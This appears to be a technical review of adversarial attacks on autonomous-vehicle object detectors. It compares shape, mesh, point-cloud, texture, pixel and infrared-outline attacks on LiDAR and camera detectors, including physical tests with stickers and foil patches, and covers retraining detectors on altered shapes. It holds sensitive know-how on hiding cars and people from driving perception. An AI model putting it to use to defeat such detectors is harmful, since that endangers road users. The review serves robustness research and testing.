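Shifts of up to 20 cm did not affect detection, though they increased the error in predicting where vehicles would go. With a limit of 1 m, the vertex search lowered AP slightly more than the latent search, but it badly distorted the car. If a car is 1.8 m wide, a 1 m limit lets its left and right sides pass through each other. This can't happen to a surface defined by a signed distance function, because it always separates an inside from an outside.

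The last column needs some explanation. The team sampled 1,000 points from each shape, counted how many fell in each square of a 100 × 100 grid seen from above, and compared the result with the same counts for their CAD vehicles. If p and q are the shares of points in a square for the two distributions, and m is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

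The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no squares. The reported values are too high to have been computed with natural logarithms. For example, if there are only two squares, and one shape has all its points in the first while the other has half in each, the average shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence is 0.31.

This measure of realism can miss serious faults because the grid ignores height. A car with a dented roof, for example, has much the same distribution from above as a normal one. The measure also favours the latent search, whose shape model was trained on CAD cars and so tends to produce similar shapes. Even so, the gap between 0.175 and 0.796 is very large and is consistent with the published pictures.

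The search method also put the mesh at a disadvantage. Moving 252 vertices means choosing 756 coordinates without gradients, whereas searching the latent space means choosing only five. The Waabi team suggest this explains the weak results at small limits. They repeated the test with a mesh of 100 triangles, which they considered small enough for Bayesian optimisation. A closed mesh of that size with no holes through it has 52 vertices, or 156 coordinates, which is still nearly eight times Frazier's recommended maximum of 20 variables. The results were almost the same. Shifts of up to 20 cm again left AP at 98.7, and shifts of up to 1 m lowered it to 45.5, with a divergence of 0.758.

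The number of coordinates is much less of an obstacle when the search uses gradients. Cheng and colleagues use them to adjust 486 coordinates, and SHIFT3D uses them to adjust 256 code numbers. The vertex search in *ADV3D* also seems to have had no smoothness term, only the limit on each coordinate, so it did not penalize crumpled surfaces. The team picked the scenario because the latent attack had worked well there, which makes that attack's result look better than it would in an average drive.

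The experiment therefore suggests that when each black-box trial takes a full simulated drive, a search over a few shape numbers can find a plausible car shape that causes poor performance, while a search over vertices mostly produces mangled shapes. It doesn't establish that smooth, modest vertex changes are harmless to detectors. Testing that would require running gradient searches over both vertices and shape codes against the same detector, in many scenes, and comparing the scores at equal levels of realism. No published experiment appears to have done this.

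### Optimised meshes outside the computer

Recent results suggest that moving the vertices of a car body can be very effective when the search can use gradients. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) attacks vehicles that share what they detect. These vehicles may stop trusting a vehicle whose reports conflict with the others. The attack uses an object that one honest vehicle misses and the others detect, so the system attributes the conflict to the vehicle that missed it.

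One of their three designs is an ordinary car mesh, and the search may move only the vertices in a limited region at its rear. In simulated traffic, PointPillars missed this car from directly behind in 90.8% of frames, meaning no predicted box overlapped it at all. It missed the unaltered car in 9.2% of frames and a plain, roughly car-sized box in 63.6%. From other directions, PointPillars still found the altered car in 61.4% of frames, compared with 74.6% for the unaltered one. When Liu and colleagues inserted the objects into real recorded scans from another dataset, the altered car raised the miss rate from 33.3% to 78.0%.

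These results come from a white-box search aimed at a 5° range of directions behind the car, which is a narrower task than hiding a car from every side. An error of up to 10° in the object's heading reduced the first miss rate to 77.7%. PointPillars also missed the plain box, whose shape was not optimised, in well over half the frames, so part of the altered car's effect may come from looking less like a car from behind.

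Liu and colleagues ran physical tests at two sizes. At full size, they built only the unoptimised starting versions of their other two designs, a hollow structure and a car with a small attachment. PointPillars missed these objects from behind in the real LiDAR scans described earlier. The full-size tests show that the basic idea behind the two designs works despite imperfect construction, but they can't show whether optimised details would too, because the objects had none.

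Liu and colleagues printed all three designs at 1:35 scale, in both their starting and optimised versions. This shows that the optimised meshes are coherent solids, not just lists of coordinates. A LiDAR scan from behind returned clear outlines for two of the designs and almost no points for the hollow one, as intended. But they report only the returned points for the miniatures, not detector results.

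A miniature is a poor substitute for a full-size car. At this scale, a 4.5 m car is 13 cm long and a 10 cm dent is 3 mm deep. The sensor's errors and the gaps between its beams don't shrink with the miniature, so details that would be visible on a real car can be lost. The altered car, the design closest to an adversarial car shape, exists only at this size. Liu and colleagues say that accurate full-size versions of the optimised meshes would need industrial manufacturing.

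The evidence in 2026 has therefore changed little since 2020. Researchers have fabricated optimised objects that ride on a car or stand beside the road, and have confirmed some of their effects with real sensors. The evidence for optimised car bodies still comes from simulation.

### Moving, adding and deleting points

The most direct attack changes the point cloud itself. It needs no mesh, shape model or simulated sensor, and each point has three coordinates to adjust. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs* argues that such attacks usually ignore how the sensor works, so a point cloud that fools a network in simulation may be impossible for a physical LiDAR to record.

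A LiDAR can record a point only on one of its beams. If an attack moves a point by δ, and e is the direction of the beam, the shift has two parts:

δ = (e · δ)e + sideways part

Changing an object's shape can move a LiDAR point along its beam, by stopping the beam earlier or later, but can't move it sideways. Suppose a beam hits a car door 20 m away, and the neighbouring beams in the same row pass 7 cm to either side. If the attack moves the point 5 cm towards the sensor, a bump on the door would have the same effect. If it moves the point 5 cm sideways, the new position lies between two beams, and no reshaping of the door will put a point there. When the direction of a shift is random, on average only a third of its squared length lies along the beam.

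Added points have a similar problem. Most beams that reach a car already produce a return, so a new surface in front of the car would block the beam and remove the old point, yet many digital attacks keep both points. (Some sensors can occasionally record two returns from one beam, for example from a window and the seat behind it.) Deleting a point through shape alone is just as hard. If the beam no longer hits the car, it continues until it hits something else, and a new point appears on the road or the wall behind. A point disappears without replacement only if the beam goes into the sky or far into the distance, or if the surface absorbs or deflects the light.

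3D-VField, a method for training detectors, shifts points only along the beam direction, which removes the worst of these problems. But matching a single scan is then too weak a test, because any set of distances, one per beam, fits some solid surface, even if that surface is covered in spikes. Once the sensor moves half a metre, its beams hit the sides of those spikes and return a completely different pattern. An attack on points has no surface from which to calculate the new scan, so it can't check whether the effect would last. SHIFT3D and the rooftop attacks can, because they change an object and then simulate the sensor again.

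Very small sideways shifts are less of a problem, since real measurements contain some error in every direction. An attacker with a laser also avoids some of these limits, because the false returns needn't come from any object. That attacker is limited by which points the equipment can create or remove. We can learn something about spoofing from point-cloud attacks that stay within the equipment's limits, but very little about how detectors handle cars with unusual bodies.

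### From single objects to whole scenes

Many point-cloud attacks target a classifier that labels a single isolated object. In the usual experiment, the points cover the whole surface of a 3D model, including the back and underside, with no ground beneath it and nothing in front of it. Zhu and colleagues point out that driving data is much sparser, since a 3D scanner may record more than 100,000 points on a car, while a LiDAR on a vehicle records hundreds or a few thousand.

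A classifier always outputs some label, so an attack succeeds by raising one label's score above another's, while hiding a car from a detector requires lowering the score of every box that covers it. But the detector receives points only from the side of the car facing the sensor, perhaps just a few dozen at long range, so the attack has less evidence to overcome. A high success rate on a classifier therefore doesn't predict whether an attack will work on a detector.

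*ShapeAdv* (2020) is a step from point attacks towards learned shape spaces. It uses an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder E that turns a point cloud P into a code and a decoder D that turns the code back into points. The attack adds a small change δ to the code instead of moving the points one by one:

P′ = D(E(P) + δ)

As in SHIFT3D, changing one number in the shape code can affect the whole object, so the points tend to move together. A chair's legs may get thicker, for example, whereas an attack that moves points separately would leave stray points around the chair.

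Unlike SHIFT3D's decoder, this one returns points without a surface, so a LiDAR beam has nothing to hit. The attack also targets a classifier of isolated objects rather than a detector. To test a detector, a researcher would have to build a surface through the new points, place it in a street scene and simulate the scan. The changes that fooled the classifier might not survive those steps, particularly if they were on the side of the object facing away from the sensor.

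An autoencoder also alters the object before any attack begins, because D(E(P)) only approximates P. If the classifier already fails on this reconstruction, the change to the latent code did not cause the failure. The baseline should therefore be the reconstructed object rather than the original. The same holds for SHIFT3D, whose starting cars are DeepSDF reconstructions.

Later work on point clouds includes *Topo-ADV* (2026) and attacks from 2025 that use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an object in many small steps. A better generator can make the altered cloud look more like a real object, but the result is evidence about detectors on the road only if the shape is placed in a scene, captured by a simulated or real sensor, and compared with an unoptimised object of similar size.

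## Comparison with attacks on textures and images

A texture attack changes an object's colours but not its shape, and a pixel attack changes only the image of the object. Neither can move a LiDAR point, so how they compare with adversarial shapes depends heavily on the detector's sensor.

### How a texture attack works

A 3D model usually stores its colours in a flat picture, the texture map, and each point on the surface has a matching place in that picture. The attack leaves the surface fixed and adjusts the map. In a simplified renderer, the colour of image pixel p is

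Iₚ = sₚ Σ_q wₚq T_q

where T_q is the colour of texture square q, wₚq is the share of the pixel that the square fills, and sₚ is the brightness of the light on that part of the car. Suppose two squares each fill half a pixel and the brightness is 0.5. Making one square redder by 0.1 then makes the pixel redder by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. The slope stays the same however large the change is. The car's outline doesn't move either, so the edge term that makes shape gradients hard to compute for cameras is zero. This may be one reason why Hull and colleagues found more attacks on texture than on shape.

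A pattern that works in one picture may fail in the next, so researchers usually minimise the average loss over many camera positions and kinds of weather. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *R-PGA* that the average can be low even when the detector still finds the car in some conditions. Their search draws each condition with a probability proportional to exp(L/τ), where L is the loss in that condition and τ is set to 1. With two conditions whose losses are 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the draws.

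Texture attacks can also produce objects that nobody could build. An earlier version of *R-PGA* reconstructed the car with colours that depended on the viewing angle, so the search could give the same door one pattern when seen from the left and another when seen from the right, which no sticker can do. *R-PGA* prevents this by storing the surface colour separately from the light that falls on it.

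Lou and colleagues optimised a pattern against YOLOv3 and tested it in the CARLA simulator on 4,320 images, covering six kinds of weather, four distances and views from every side. The pattern lowered YOLOv3's AP from 0.525 to 0.023. The average AP across YOLOv3 and five detectors not used in the optimisation fell from 0.613 to 0.068. The pattern transferred much less well to two larger models, lowering AP from 0.899 to 0.742 for DINO and from 0.939 to 0.675 for GLIP.

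They also printed the pattern on stickers and put them on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. YOLOv3's AP, averaged over strong, normal and low light, fell from 0.913 to 0.284. With an older pattern, DTA, on the same model car, AP was 0.833, so covering a car in a strange pattern isn't enough by itself to cause such a large drop.

A miniature car is a better test for a camera than for a LiDAR, because from 20 to 50 cm away it fills as much of the picture as a real car at 4.8 to 12 m. But the test doesn't cover a full-size car, the longer distances at which a vehicle must start braking, or dirt and reflections on real paint.

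### How a pixel attack differs

A pixel attack changes an image after the camera has taken it. It uses only the gradient of the detector's score with respect to each pixel, so it needs no renderer, and it can change the sky and the road as well as the car. The attack is usually limited in how far it can change each colour value. A common limit is 8 steps out of 255, which most people would not notice.

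The changes an image attack makes don't have to correspond to anything in the street. It could alter the same door in contradictory ways for two cameras, or in two successive frames from one camera, whereas a texture attack has to use the same altered door in every image.

Defences against one kind of attack therefore need not work against the other. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *OBJVanish*, tested this in *SABER* with BEVDet, a detector that combines six camera views into a map seen from above. They fine-tuned it for two epochs on data in which 10% of the images contained pixel attacks, then placed a patterned object beside the vehicles in each scene. Compared with a plain grey object, the pattern still lowered the detector's mean AP over all object classes by 38%, from 0.237 to 0.147, while the ordinary detector's fell by 51%. The extra training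 helped only a little, even though the pattern had been optimised against the ordinary detector.

A search over an image generator's latent code lies somewhere between these two attacks. The generator turns a short code into a picture, so the search can produce a believable photograph of a car that a detector misses. But the picture has no 3D surface, so we can't walk round the car, place it in another street or scan it with a LiDAR. Two similar codes may also give pictures that no single car could produce. An optimiser can search DeepSDF's codes in much the same way, but each code gives a 3D shape that a simulator can render from any angle.

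### Texture and shape on the same cars

Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*. They tried to hide cars from detectors in overhead images by changing the cars' texture, shape or both. They used the same cars and the same three detectors (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5) each time.

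The experiment used a differentiable renderer to place cars on satellite images with the real vehicles removed. A single texture map or deformation map had to work on every car. The deformation map is a 64 × 64 grid of numbers that pushes the car's vertices outwards from its centre, equally on the left and right. A generative network made the original car meshes, but the search didn't change that network's codes, so the study compares texture with mesh deformation rather than with a learned shape space.

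Yeghiazaryan and colleagues define the success rate as

(cars newly missed − cars newly found) / cars found before the attack

If a detector finds 100 ordinary cars, and after the attack misses 80 of them but finds 5 others it had missed before, the rate is 75%. This is stricter than the usual success rate, which would be 80% because it doesn't count the 5 new detections.

They measured practicality in two ways. For deformations, it is 1 minus the perturbation magnitude, which is the largest allowed displacement as a share of the car's width. They chose the magnitude that gave the highest harmonic mean of practicality and success. They also scored every attack +1, 0 or −1 on production cost, installation and driving, separately for texture and shape, so the total can range from −6 to +6.

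The team then rendered the same attacks again in Blender, which has more realistic lighting and played no part in the search. These are averages over the three detectors:

| Attack | Largest displacement | Success, first renderer (%) | Success, Blender (%) | AP lost, first renderer (points) | AP lost, Blender (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any texture | none | 95.8 | 70.0 | 51.0 | 63.2 |
| Texture in 15 cm squares | none | 94.8 | 63.8 | 53.3 | 59.0 |
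| Squares in five set colours, windows left clear | none | 12.7 | 44.6 | 2.5 | 38.3 |
| Random squares in five colours | none | 3.2 | 20.2 | 0.6 | 17.8 |
| Shape only | 40% of width | 89.8 | 78.9 | 53.2 | 72.5 |
| Shape plus squares in five set colours | 20% of width | 89.3 | 77.9 | 37.8 | 71.2 |

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that shape alone is less effective than unrestricted texture, but only the success rate in the first renderer supports this. Shape did better on the other three measures, by 2 to 9 points. They also say that adding shape to a restricted texture makes it nearly as effective as an unrestricted one, which is roughly right for success rates. The combination never beats shape alone, but it needs only half the deformation.

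That reduction matters because the deformations are so large. On a car 1.8 m wide, a magnitude of 0.4 allows a vertex to move by 72 cm. If both sides moved that far outwards, the car would be 3.24 m wide, considerably wider than a lorry. A detector trained on ordinary cars could reasonably miss such an object. The combined attack allows 36 cm, still far more than any normal bodywork modification.

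The printed formula passes the map's values through a sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5, so a blank map pushes every vertex out by half the limit. If the program does this too, the search begins with a car that is already enlarged. The study includes random textures as a control but no random deformations, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the optimised shape and how much from the car being too big.

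The lighting in Blender weakened the unconstrained texture by 26 points and the shape by 11, which fits the idea that colours depend more on lighting than geometry does. But the detectors were also easier to disturb in Blender, where even random squares reached 20.2%, so the two renderers aren't equally demanding tests.

Limiting the texture to 15 cm squares made little difference to its success in the first renderer, probably because the camera could resolve hardly anything smaller. The aerial photographs have one pixel for every 12.5 cm, so a car covers only about 36 by 14 pixels. A street camera a few metres away would capture much finer patterns, so the restriction could matter more there.

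On the practicality scale, unconstrained texture and shape alone both score −3. The texture needs a full vinyl wrap, which costs at least $2,000 and covers the windows, and the shape needs new bodywork. Squares in five set colours with clear windows score +3, and combining shape with coloured squares scores −2. The researchers based these scores on judgement, not measured costs, and giving new bodywork the same total as a wrap overrates its practicality.

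The whole study is simulated, and the attacked detectors were trained only on synthetic images. On real photographs, their AP ranged from 49% to 64%, while the same networks trained on real photographs reached 80% to 96%. The comparison between texture and shape is therefore more informative about these weak detectors viewing scenes from above than about a good detector mounted on a car.

### A white outline and a cold one

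An outline filled with one colour removes texture from the comparison altogether. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* describes such an outline as a sum of rotating arrows:

F(t) = Σₖ cₖ e^(ikt), with k from −K to K

As t runs from 0 to 2π, F(t) traces the outline once. Its real part gives the horizontal position and its imaginary part gives the vertical position. If c₁ is 1 and all other coefficients are 0, the outline is a circle. Setting c₋₂ to 0.2 as well turns it into a rounded triangle whose distance from the centre varies between 0.8 and 1.2. Larger values of K allow finer detail. With K = 10, the search adjusts 21 complex coefficients, or 42 real numbers.

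To turn the outline into a picture, the program calculates how many times the curve winds round each pixel, which is 1 inside a simple outline and 0 outside. An approximate version of this calculation has a gradient, so the program can use the detector's score to adjust the coefficients. Extra terms in the loss keep the higher coefficients small, because large ones produce spikes. Like a latent code, the list of coefficients is short, but this representation isn't learned from examples, so it doesn't favour outlines that resemble real objects.

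The researchers pasted a white shape over a person, at 60% of the height and width of the person's bounding box. In their example, the optimised outline lowered YOLOv3's score for the person to 15.9%. A rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle and a star of similar area left the score between 93.2% and 94.9%, so how much of the person was covered can't explain the difference.

Which parts of the body the shape covers could still matter. A spiky outline can reach the head, hands and feet, while a compact ellipse of the same area covers only the torso. Random outlines with the same number of coefficients would have been a better control than four simple shapes. In the study's wider test on 140 images, optimised outlines also worked against RetinaNet and FCOS, but only the comparison with simple shapes separates the effect of geometry from that of occlusion.

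A flat outline is also much weaker evidence about 3D objects. The program pastes it onto the picture, so it always faces the camera and has the right size. A real board turned by 60° would look half as wide. A solid object's outline would change with the viewing direction, and its shading would change as the light moves. The white patch also covers a person without changing their body, whereas SHIFT3D alters the body of the car that the detector has to find. The researchers leave 3D surfaces to future work and suggest a version of the Fourier series for meshes.

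*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (Yong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the flat version of the attack with physical objects. A thermal infrared camera records heat, so changing the colour of paint has little effect on the image. But a piece of insulating foil blocks a person's body heat and appears as a dark patch. The attack uses the outline of this patch to mislead the detector, as attacks on ordinary cameras use colours.

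They cut one optimised outline from foil and had a person hold it while walking from 45 m to 15 m from the camera. The percentages are the share of cases in which YOLOv3's score for the person fell below the threshold:

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the patch hid the person in almost all cases beyond 25 m and in less than a third of cases closer up. At a threshold of 0.1, the detector nearly always found the person. In separate trials, the detector found a person without foil standing alongside with high confidence, so distance alone probably doesn't explain the misses. But the walking test has no figures for a person without foil or with a plain square of foil, which might also have hidden the person some of the time.

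This is physical evidence that an optimised outline can affect a detector. However, the patch is flat, so a LiDAR would detect only a thin sheet in front of a person.

### Attacks on cameras and on several sensors

*SABER* optimises both the texture and the shape of an object to disrupt the detection of vehicles around it. The object starts as a grey cylinder, 2 m high and 60 cm across, standing 10 cm from a vehicle's rear corner. The search can move each of its 1,642 vertices by up to 10 cm.

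Li and colleagues optimised the shape and the colours separately to see how much each contributed. The mean AP of BEVDet was 0.309 in the original scenes:

| Object beside the vehicles | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| Plain grey cylinder | 0.263 |
| Optimised shape, still grey | 0.252 |
| Optimised colours, still a cylinder | 0.136 |
| Both | 0.130 |

The optimised shape lowered AP by 0.011 and the optimised colours by 0.127, about twelve times as much. These figures exaggerate the total effect, because the program drew the object in full even where a nearer vehicle should have hidden part of it. When occlusion was handled correctly, the object with both changes lowered AP only to 0.160.

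The object's overall shape mattered more than the 10 cm adjustments. Starting the search from a cube produced an object that lowered AP to 0.088, compared with 0.153 when it started from a sphere of roughly similar volume. Li and colleagues suggest that the cube's resemblance to a vehicle helps the colours to form misleading patterns. The patterns on its faces looked something like pedestrians, and those on its edges something like traffic cones. The shape in this attack seems to matter mainly because it provides a surface for these patterns.

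For the physical test, *SABER* kept the cylinder's geometry fixed and printed only the texture. One stereo camera was moved between six positions to imitate a car with six cameras. The paper shows examples in which the detector misplaced a vehicle, reported an extra one or failed to detect one, but gives no success rate. The printed colours also differed from those on the screen, which weakened the attack. The test therefore supports the texture part of *SABER* but provides no evidence about optimised shapes.

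For detectors that also use LiDAR, shape can matter much more. Cui and colleagues tested colour and geometry separately on their traffic cone, and took the highest score among boxes centred within 1 m of it. BEVFusion and DeepInteraction both combine cameras with LiDAR:

| Version of the cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Colours changed | 0.368 | 0.028 |
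| Geometry changed | 0.243 | 0.338 |
| Both changed | 0.180 | 0.017 |

Changing the cone's shape impaired BEVFusion more than changing its colour did, while the colour change almost stopped DeepInteraction from detecting the cone. This seems to be because the two networks rely on different sensors. When Cui and colleagues gave the detectors the LiDAR points of the fully altered cone but the camera images of the ordinary one, the score fell to 0.241 for BEVFusion and only to 0.366 for DeepInteraction. With altered images and ordinary points, BEVFusion scored 0.372 and DeepInteraction 0.049.

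The comparison slightly favoured colour, because only the colour search used gradients. A better shape search might have made geometry look stronger. However, the shape search could move surface points by up to 10 cm, which is a lot on a traffic cone. All the tests used recorded scenes with the cone added digitally.

Different geometry attacks can also give very different results on the same detector. MSF-ADV, an older mesh attack adapted to the same task, lowered DeepInteraction's score from 0.462 to 0.185 but barely changed BEVFusion's, which went from 0.473 to 0.472. Someone who tried only that attack might have concluded that BEVFusion was immune to changes in shape.

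### The five kinds of attack side by side

The table compares the attacks as researchers have carried them out. The search sizes are examples, since most of these methods can use more or fewer numbers.

| Attack | Sensor affected | Numbers to search | Visible to people? | Cost to build | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shape | LiDAR and camera, though the main tests used LiDAR | 5 in Adv3D, 256 in SHIFT3D | Yes, as an unusual car | Very high for a working car, lower for an opaque shell | None |
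| Mesh | LiDAR and camera | 486 for a rooftop sphere, 4,926 for the *SABER* cylinder | Usually, as dents or an odd object | Low for a printed object, high for a car body | Real LiDAR tests of printed objects; optimised car bodies only as miniatures |
| Points | LiDAR | 3 per point, so often thousands | No change to the object | No object to build, but a real attack needs laser equipment | Spoofing of some points, not free editing of a scan |
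| Texture | Camera, and sometimes LiDAR return strength | 3,072 to 786,432 in the overhead study | Usually very | From a few stickers to a $2,000 wrap | Stickers on a model car, a printed cylinder |
| Pixels | Camera | About 150,000 for a small colour image | Hardly | Nothing to build, but the attacker needs access to the image data | None, since the change exists only in the data |

Latent shape attacks have the smallest search spaces in the table, but there is no evidence that they work on physical objects. Someone who wanted to hide a particular car from a camera would have little reason to rebuild its body when stickers can be so effective.

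The choice is different for someone testing a LiDAR detector, because a painted pattern may not change the detector's input at all. A tester also wants to find failures that could occur by accident, and a car covered in an optimised pattern almost certainly won't appear in traffic unless someone puts it there.

### Why the success rates don't form a ranking

The 95.8% for overhead textures and the 88% for infrared foil don't show that texture is stronger, because the rates count different things. The overhead study subtracts newly found cars from newly missed ones, while the infrared study counts scores below a threshold. *SABER* counts how many fewer vehicles the detector finds with the optimised object than with the plain one. *R-PGA* reports AP, which isn't a success rate.

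If a paper reports results at only one threshold, an attack can look excellent or useless depending on which threshold it is. At 25 to 35 m, the same foil succeeds 88% of the time at a threshold of 0.5 and 11% at 0.1. The success rate of an earlier infrared attack that Yong and colleagues reproduced fell from about 95% at a threshold of 0.8 to 10% at 0.6.

As with the rooftop objects, the measured success rate depends on the rule for matching boxes. *SABER* reports a success rate against BEVFormer of 24.5% when a box needs an IoU of 0.3 to count as a detection, and 46.7% when it needs 0.7.

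AP can also stay high when confidence scores fall sharply. In their digital tests, Yong and colleagues lowered YOLOv3's average confidence by 0.72, but its AP fell only from 1.0 to 0.91. The same kind of attack lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 0.21. The attack on YOLOv3 looks like a failure if judged by AP alone, but a vehicle that ignored boxes with confidence below 0.5 would have missed most of the people in those tests.

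The attacks also differ greatly in how widely they have to work, so a lower success rate on a harder task may reflect a stronger attack. SHIFT3D finds a new shape for each scene, while the overhead study needs one map that works on every car. The pattern in *R-PGA* has to work from all sides, but the white outline only has to work in the picture it was made for.

Researchers who avoided all these problems would still have to decide how much change to allow in each attack. For the two fusion detectors, Cui and colleagues let colours on the cone change by up to 40% of their full range, which can't be measured in the same unit as a movement of 10 cm. Money might work as a common measure. A researcher could give each attack the same budget for altering a real car, then test both cars on the same road with the same detectors. No published study seems to have done this.

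## Using adversarial shapes to test and train detectors

Researchers look for adversarial shapes either to learn what an attacker could build or to find a detector's weaknesses before it is used on the road. Li and colleagues treat their hidden pedestrians as a possible attack and call for detectors that can withstand "generative threats", although the objects in their field tests were ordinary things people carry or push. Chen and colleagues and the Waabi team present their reshaped cars as test cases.

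An attacker needs an object that hides its target during the whole approach and is affordable to build. It doesn't have to resemble anything common. The rooftop object suits an attacker well because one copy fits any small car, whereas SHIFT3D is a poor fit because it produces a different car body for every scene. Cheng and colleagues, who study physical attacks, have released open code and a standard protocol so that others can test the same objects on other detectors.

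A tester needs realistic shapes that cover different causes of failure. If the failing car could not exist, an engineer may waste time fixing the wrong thing, and a hundred failures with the same cause are little more useful than one. *ADV3D* argues that companies mostly vary how other road users move in simulation and test only the planner, so they never cover shape. Covering it takes a lot of computation. Searching one scenario, with 100 simulated drives, took 19.6 hours on one graphics processor, so searching all 100 scenarios would take about 82 days on one processor, or less than a day on 100.

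Neither system reports a measure of coverage. The closest thing is the labels Chen and colleagues give five examples: a smaller windscreen on the SUV, a lower chassis on the sports car and the convertible, and a shorter chassis on the wagon and the coupe. An engineer can use these labels to decide which cars to look for. But the labels only describe what changed, and something else that changed at the same time could have caused the low score.

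### Would anyone build the car?

Adversarial car bodies seem to be a minor security problem, because hardly any attacker would build a whole car body. Stickers and roof cargo cost far less, and an attacker who wants to cause a crash has simpler ways to do it.

An unusual real vehicle can also cause the same miss with no attacker involved. If one car in 100,000 had a shape that a detector misses, a fleet that passes a million cars a day would encounter ten of them. In Adv3D's one test of this kind, the worst ordinary vehicle in the library did almost as much harm as the optimised shape.

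Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *3D-VField* with CrashD, a synthetic dataset of damaged and rare cars whose shapes were not optimised against any detector. They crashed cars in a driving simulator and scanned them with a simulated 64-beam LiDAR from 10 to 40 m away, then repaired the same cars and scanned them again in the same places.

PointPillars, trained on the German KITTI dataset, had an AP of 65.2 on normal cars before a crash and 43.7 after it. For old cars and sports cars, the AP was 34.1 before and 22.5 after.

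Many of these failures are probably badly fitting boxes rather than missed cars. The figures require a 3D IoU of 0.7, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the AP on undamaged normal cars from 65.2 to 98.9. The scenes also contain only cars in an otherwise empty car park. CrashD therefore shows that unusual car bodies cause detection errors without an attacker, but it does not measure how many such cars a vehicle would miss.

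### Retraining on SHIFT3D's shapes

If a search finds shapes that a detector handles badly, an engineer can add them to the training data. Chen and colleagues tried this in a pilot study. They took 2,000 scenes containing adversarial versions of their five starting cars and trained PointPillars on them for one epoch, a single pass through the data. They then tested it on another 500 scenes:

| | Before retraining | After retraining | Change |
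|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shapes, AUC | 0.751 | 0.774 | +0.023 |
| Adversarial shapes, AUC | 0.482 | 0.514 | +0.032 |
| Gap between them | 0.269 | 0.260 | −0.009 |
| Ordinary Waymo vehicles, AP from above (%) | 82.3 | 82.6 | +0.3 |

Retraining improved detection of the adversarial shapes without worsening performance on ordinary traffic. But it improved detection of the starting shapes nearly as much, so the gap between the two closed by only about 3%. Most of what the detector learned seems to apply to any car inserted this way, perhaps because simulated cars have unusually clean surfaces and lose no points. Retraining on 2,000 scenes with the unaltered starting cars would have shown how much of the gain came from the adversarial shapes.

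The test scenes used the same five cars as the training scenes, so the trial doesn't show whether the benefit extends to a van or a pickup.

Chen and colleagues also don't say, in either version of the paper, whether they searched for new adversarial shapes after retraining. They seem not to have, because their main experiment produced 500 shapes for each of five cars, and that total of 2,500 equals the 2,000 shapes used for training plus the 500 used for testing. If they reused those shapes, the retrained detector was tested only on attacks designed against the original detector, and a new search would probably lower the score below 0.514.

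The retraining was very light. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the Adam optimiser and one scene per step, each weight could move by only about 0.0002 in total. Such a small change was unlikely to damage ordinary performance, and it can't show what heavier training would achieve.

More extensive training would need a steady supply of new adversarial shapes, and each SHIFT3D search takes 40 rounds of rendering and detection. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* describes a method for rooftop objects that needs less computation. Tu and colleagues update the object once for every update of the detector, and replace it with a new random object at regular intervals. They also tried training with random closed meshes on car roofs, without optimising them. They report that these defences made the detector much less likely to miss cars with unusual objects on their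 roofs.

The same scheme could work with latent codes, with one update to the latent code for each training step. No one appears to have tried it, and *ADV3D* leaves training on its shapes to future work.

### Training on learned deformations

The best evidence that altered shapes can improve a detector comes from a method without a shape model. Lehner and colleagues fill a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, spaced 20 cm apart. Each arrow sets how far and in which direction nearby LiDAR points move. Gradient descent adjusts the arrows to lower the detector's scores, using nearly the same loss as SHIFT3D. But one set of arrows is optimized for all the cars in the training data that face roughly the same way, so the method learns general deformations, not a separate one for each car.

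Points move only along their laser beams, so the sideways part of an arrow has no effect. No component of an arrow may exceed 30 cm, and each point's shift combines the two nearest arrows to keep the surface smooth. (As printed, the formula for combining them gives the farther arrow more weight, which is the reverse of normal interpolation and may be a slip.)

Lehner and colleagues learned six fields for each of 12 ranges of orientation. During training, they deformed one random object per scene. They trained detectors only on KITTI and then tested them, without further training, on CrashD and on Waymo's American traffic. These are the AP values:

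| Detector | KITTI, moderate | Waymo | CrashD, normal damaged | CrashD, rare undamaged | CrashD, rare damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 77.1 | 40.9 | 43.7 | 34.1 | 22.5 |
| With deformations | 77.1 | 44.6 | 52.9 | 43.4 | 30.4 |
| SECOND | 78.7 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 32.8 |
| With deformations | 78.6 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 47.5 | 36.1 |
| Part-A² | 79.2 | 49.8 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 52.3 |
| With deformations | 79.3 | 56.1 | 73.8 | 81.1 | 61.3 |

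The deformations helped all three detectors on unfamiliar cars and made almost no difference on KITTI. Lehner and colleagues learned them only against PointPillars, so the benefit carried over to other networks.

Rescaling the training cars to the average dimensions in Waymo raised PointPillars' score on Waymo from 40.9 to 49.3, more than twice the gain from the deformations, though this requires knowing the average dimensions in advance. Combining rescaling with the deformations gave 51.3. SHIFT3D's codes can't change a car's size, so its shapes would not address size differences, while Adv3D's width and length factors would.

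Stronger attacks did not make better training data. In this comparison, all with PointPillars, the second column gives the share of detected cars that the deformation makes the detector lose:

| Deformation used in training | Cars lost (%) | Waymo AP | CrashD AP, rare damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.9 | 22.5 |
| Unlearned arrows, with all constraints | 10.1 | 41.6 | 21.8 |
| Learned arrows, no constraints | 97.7 | 41.0 | 27.6 |
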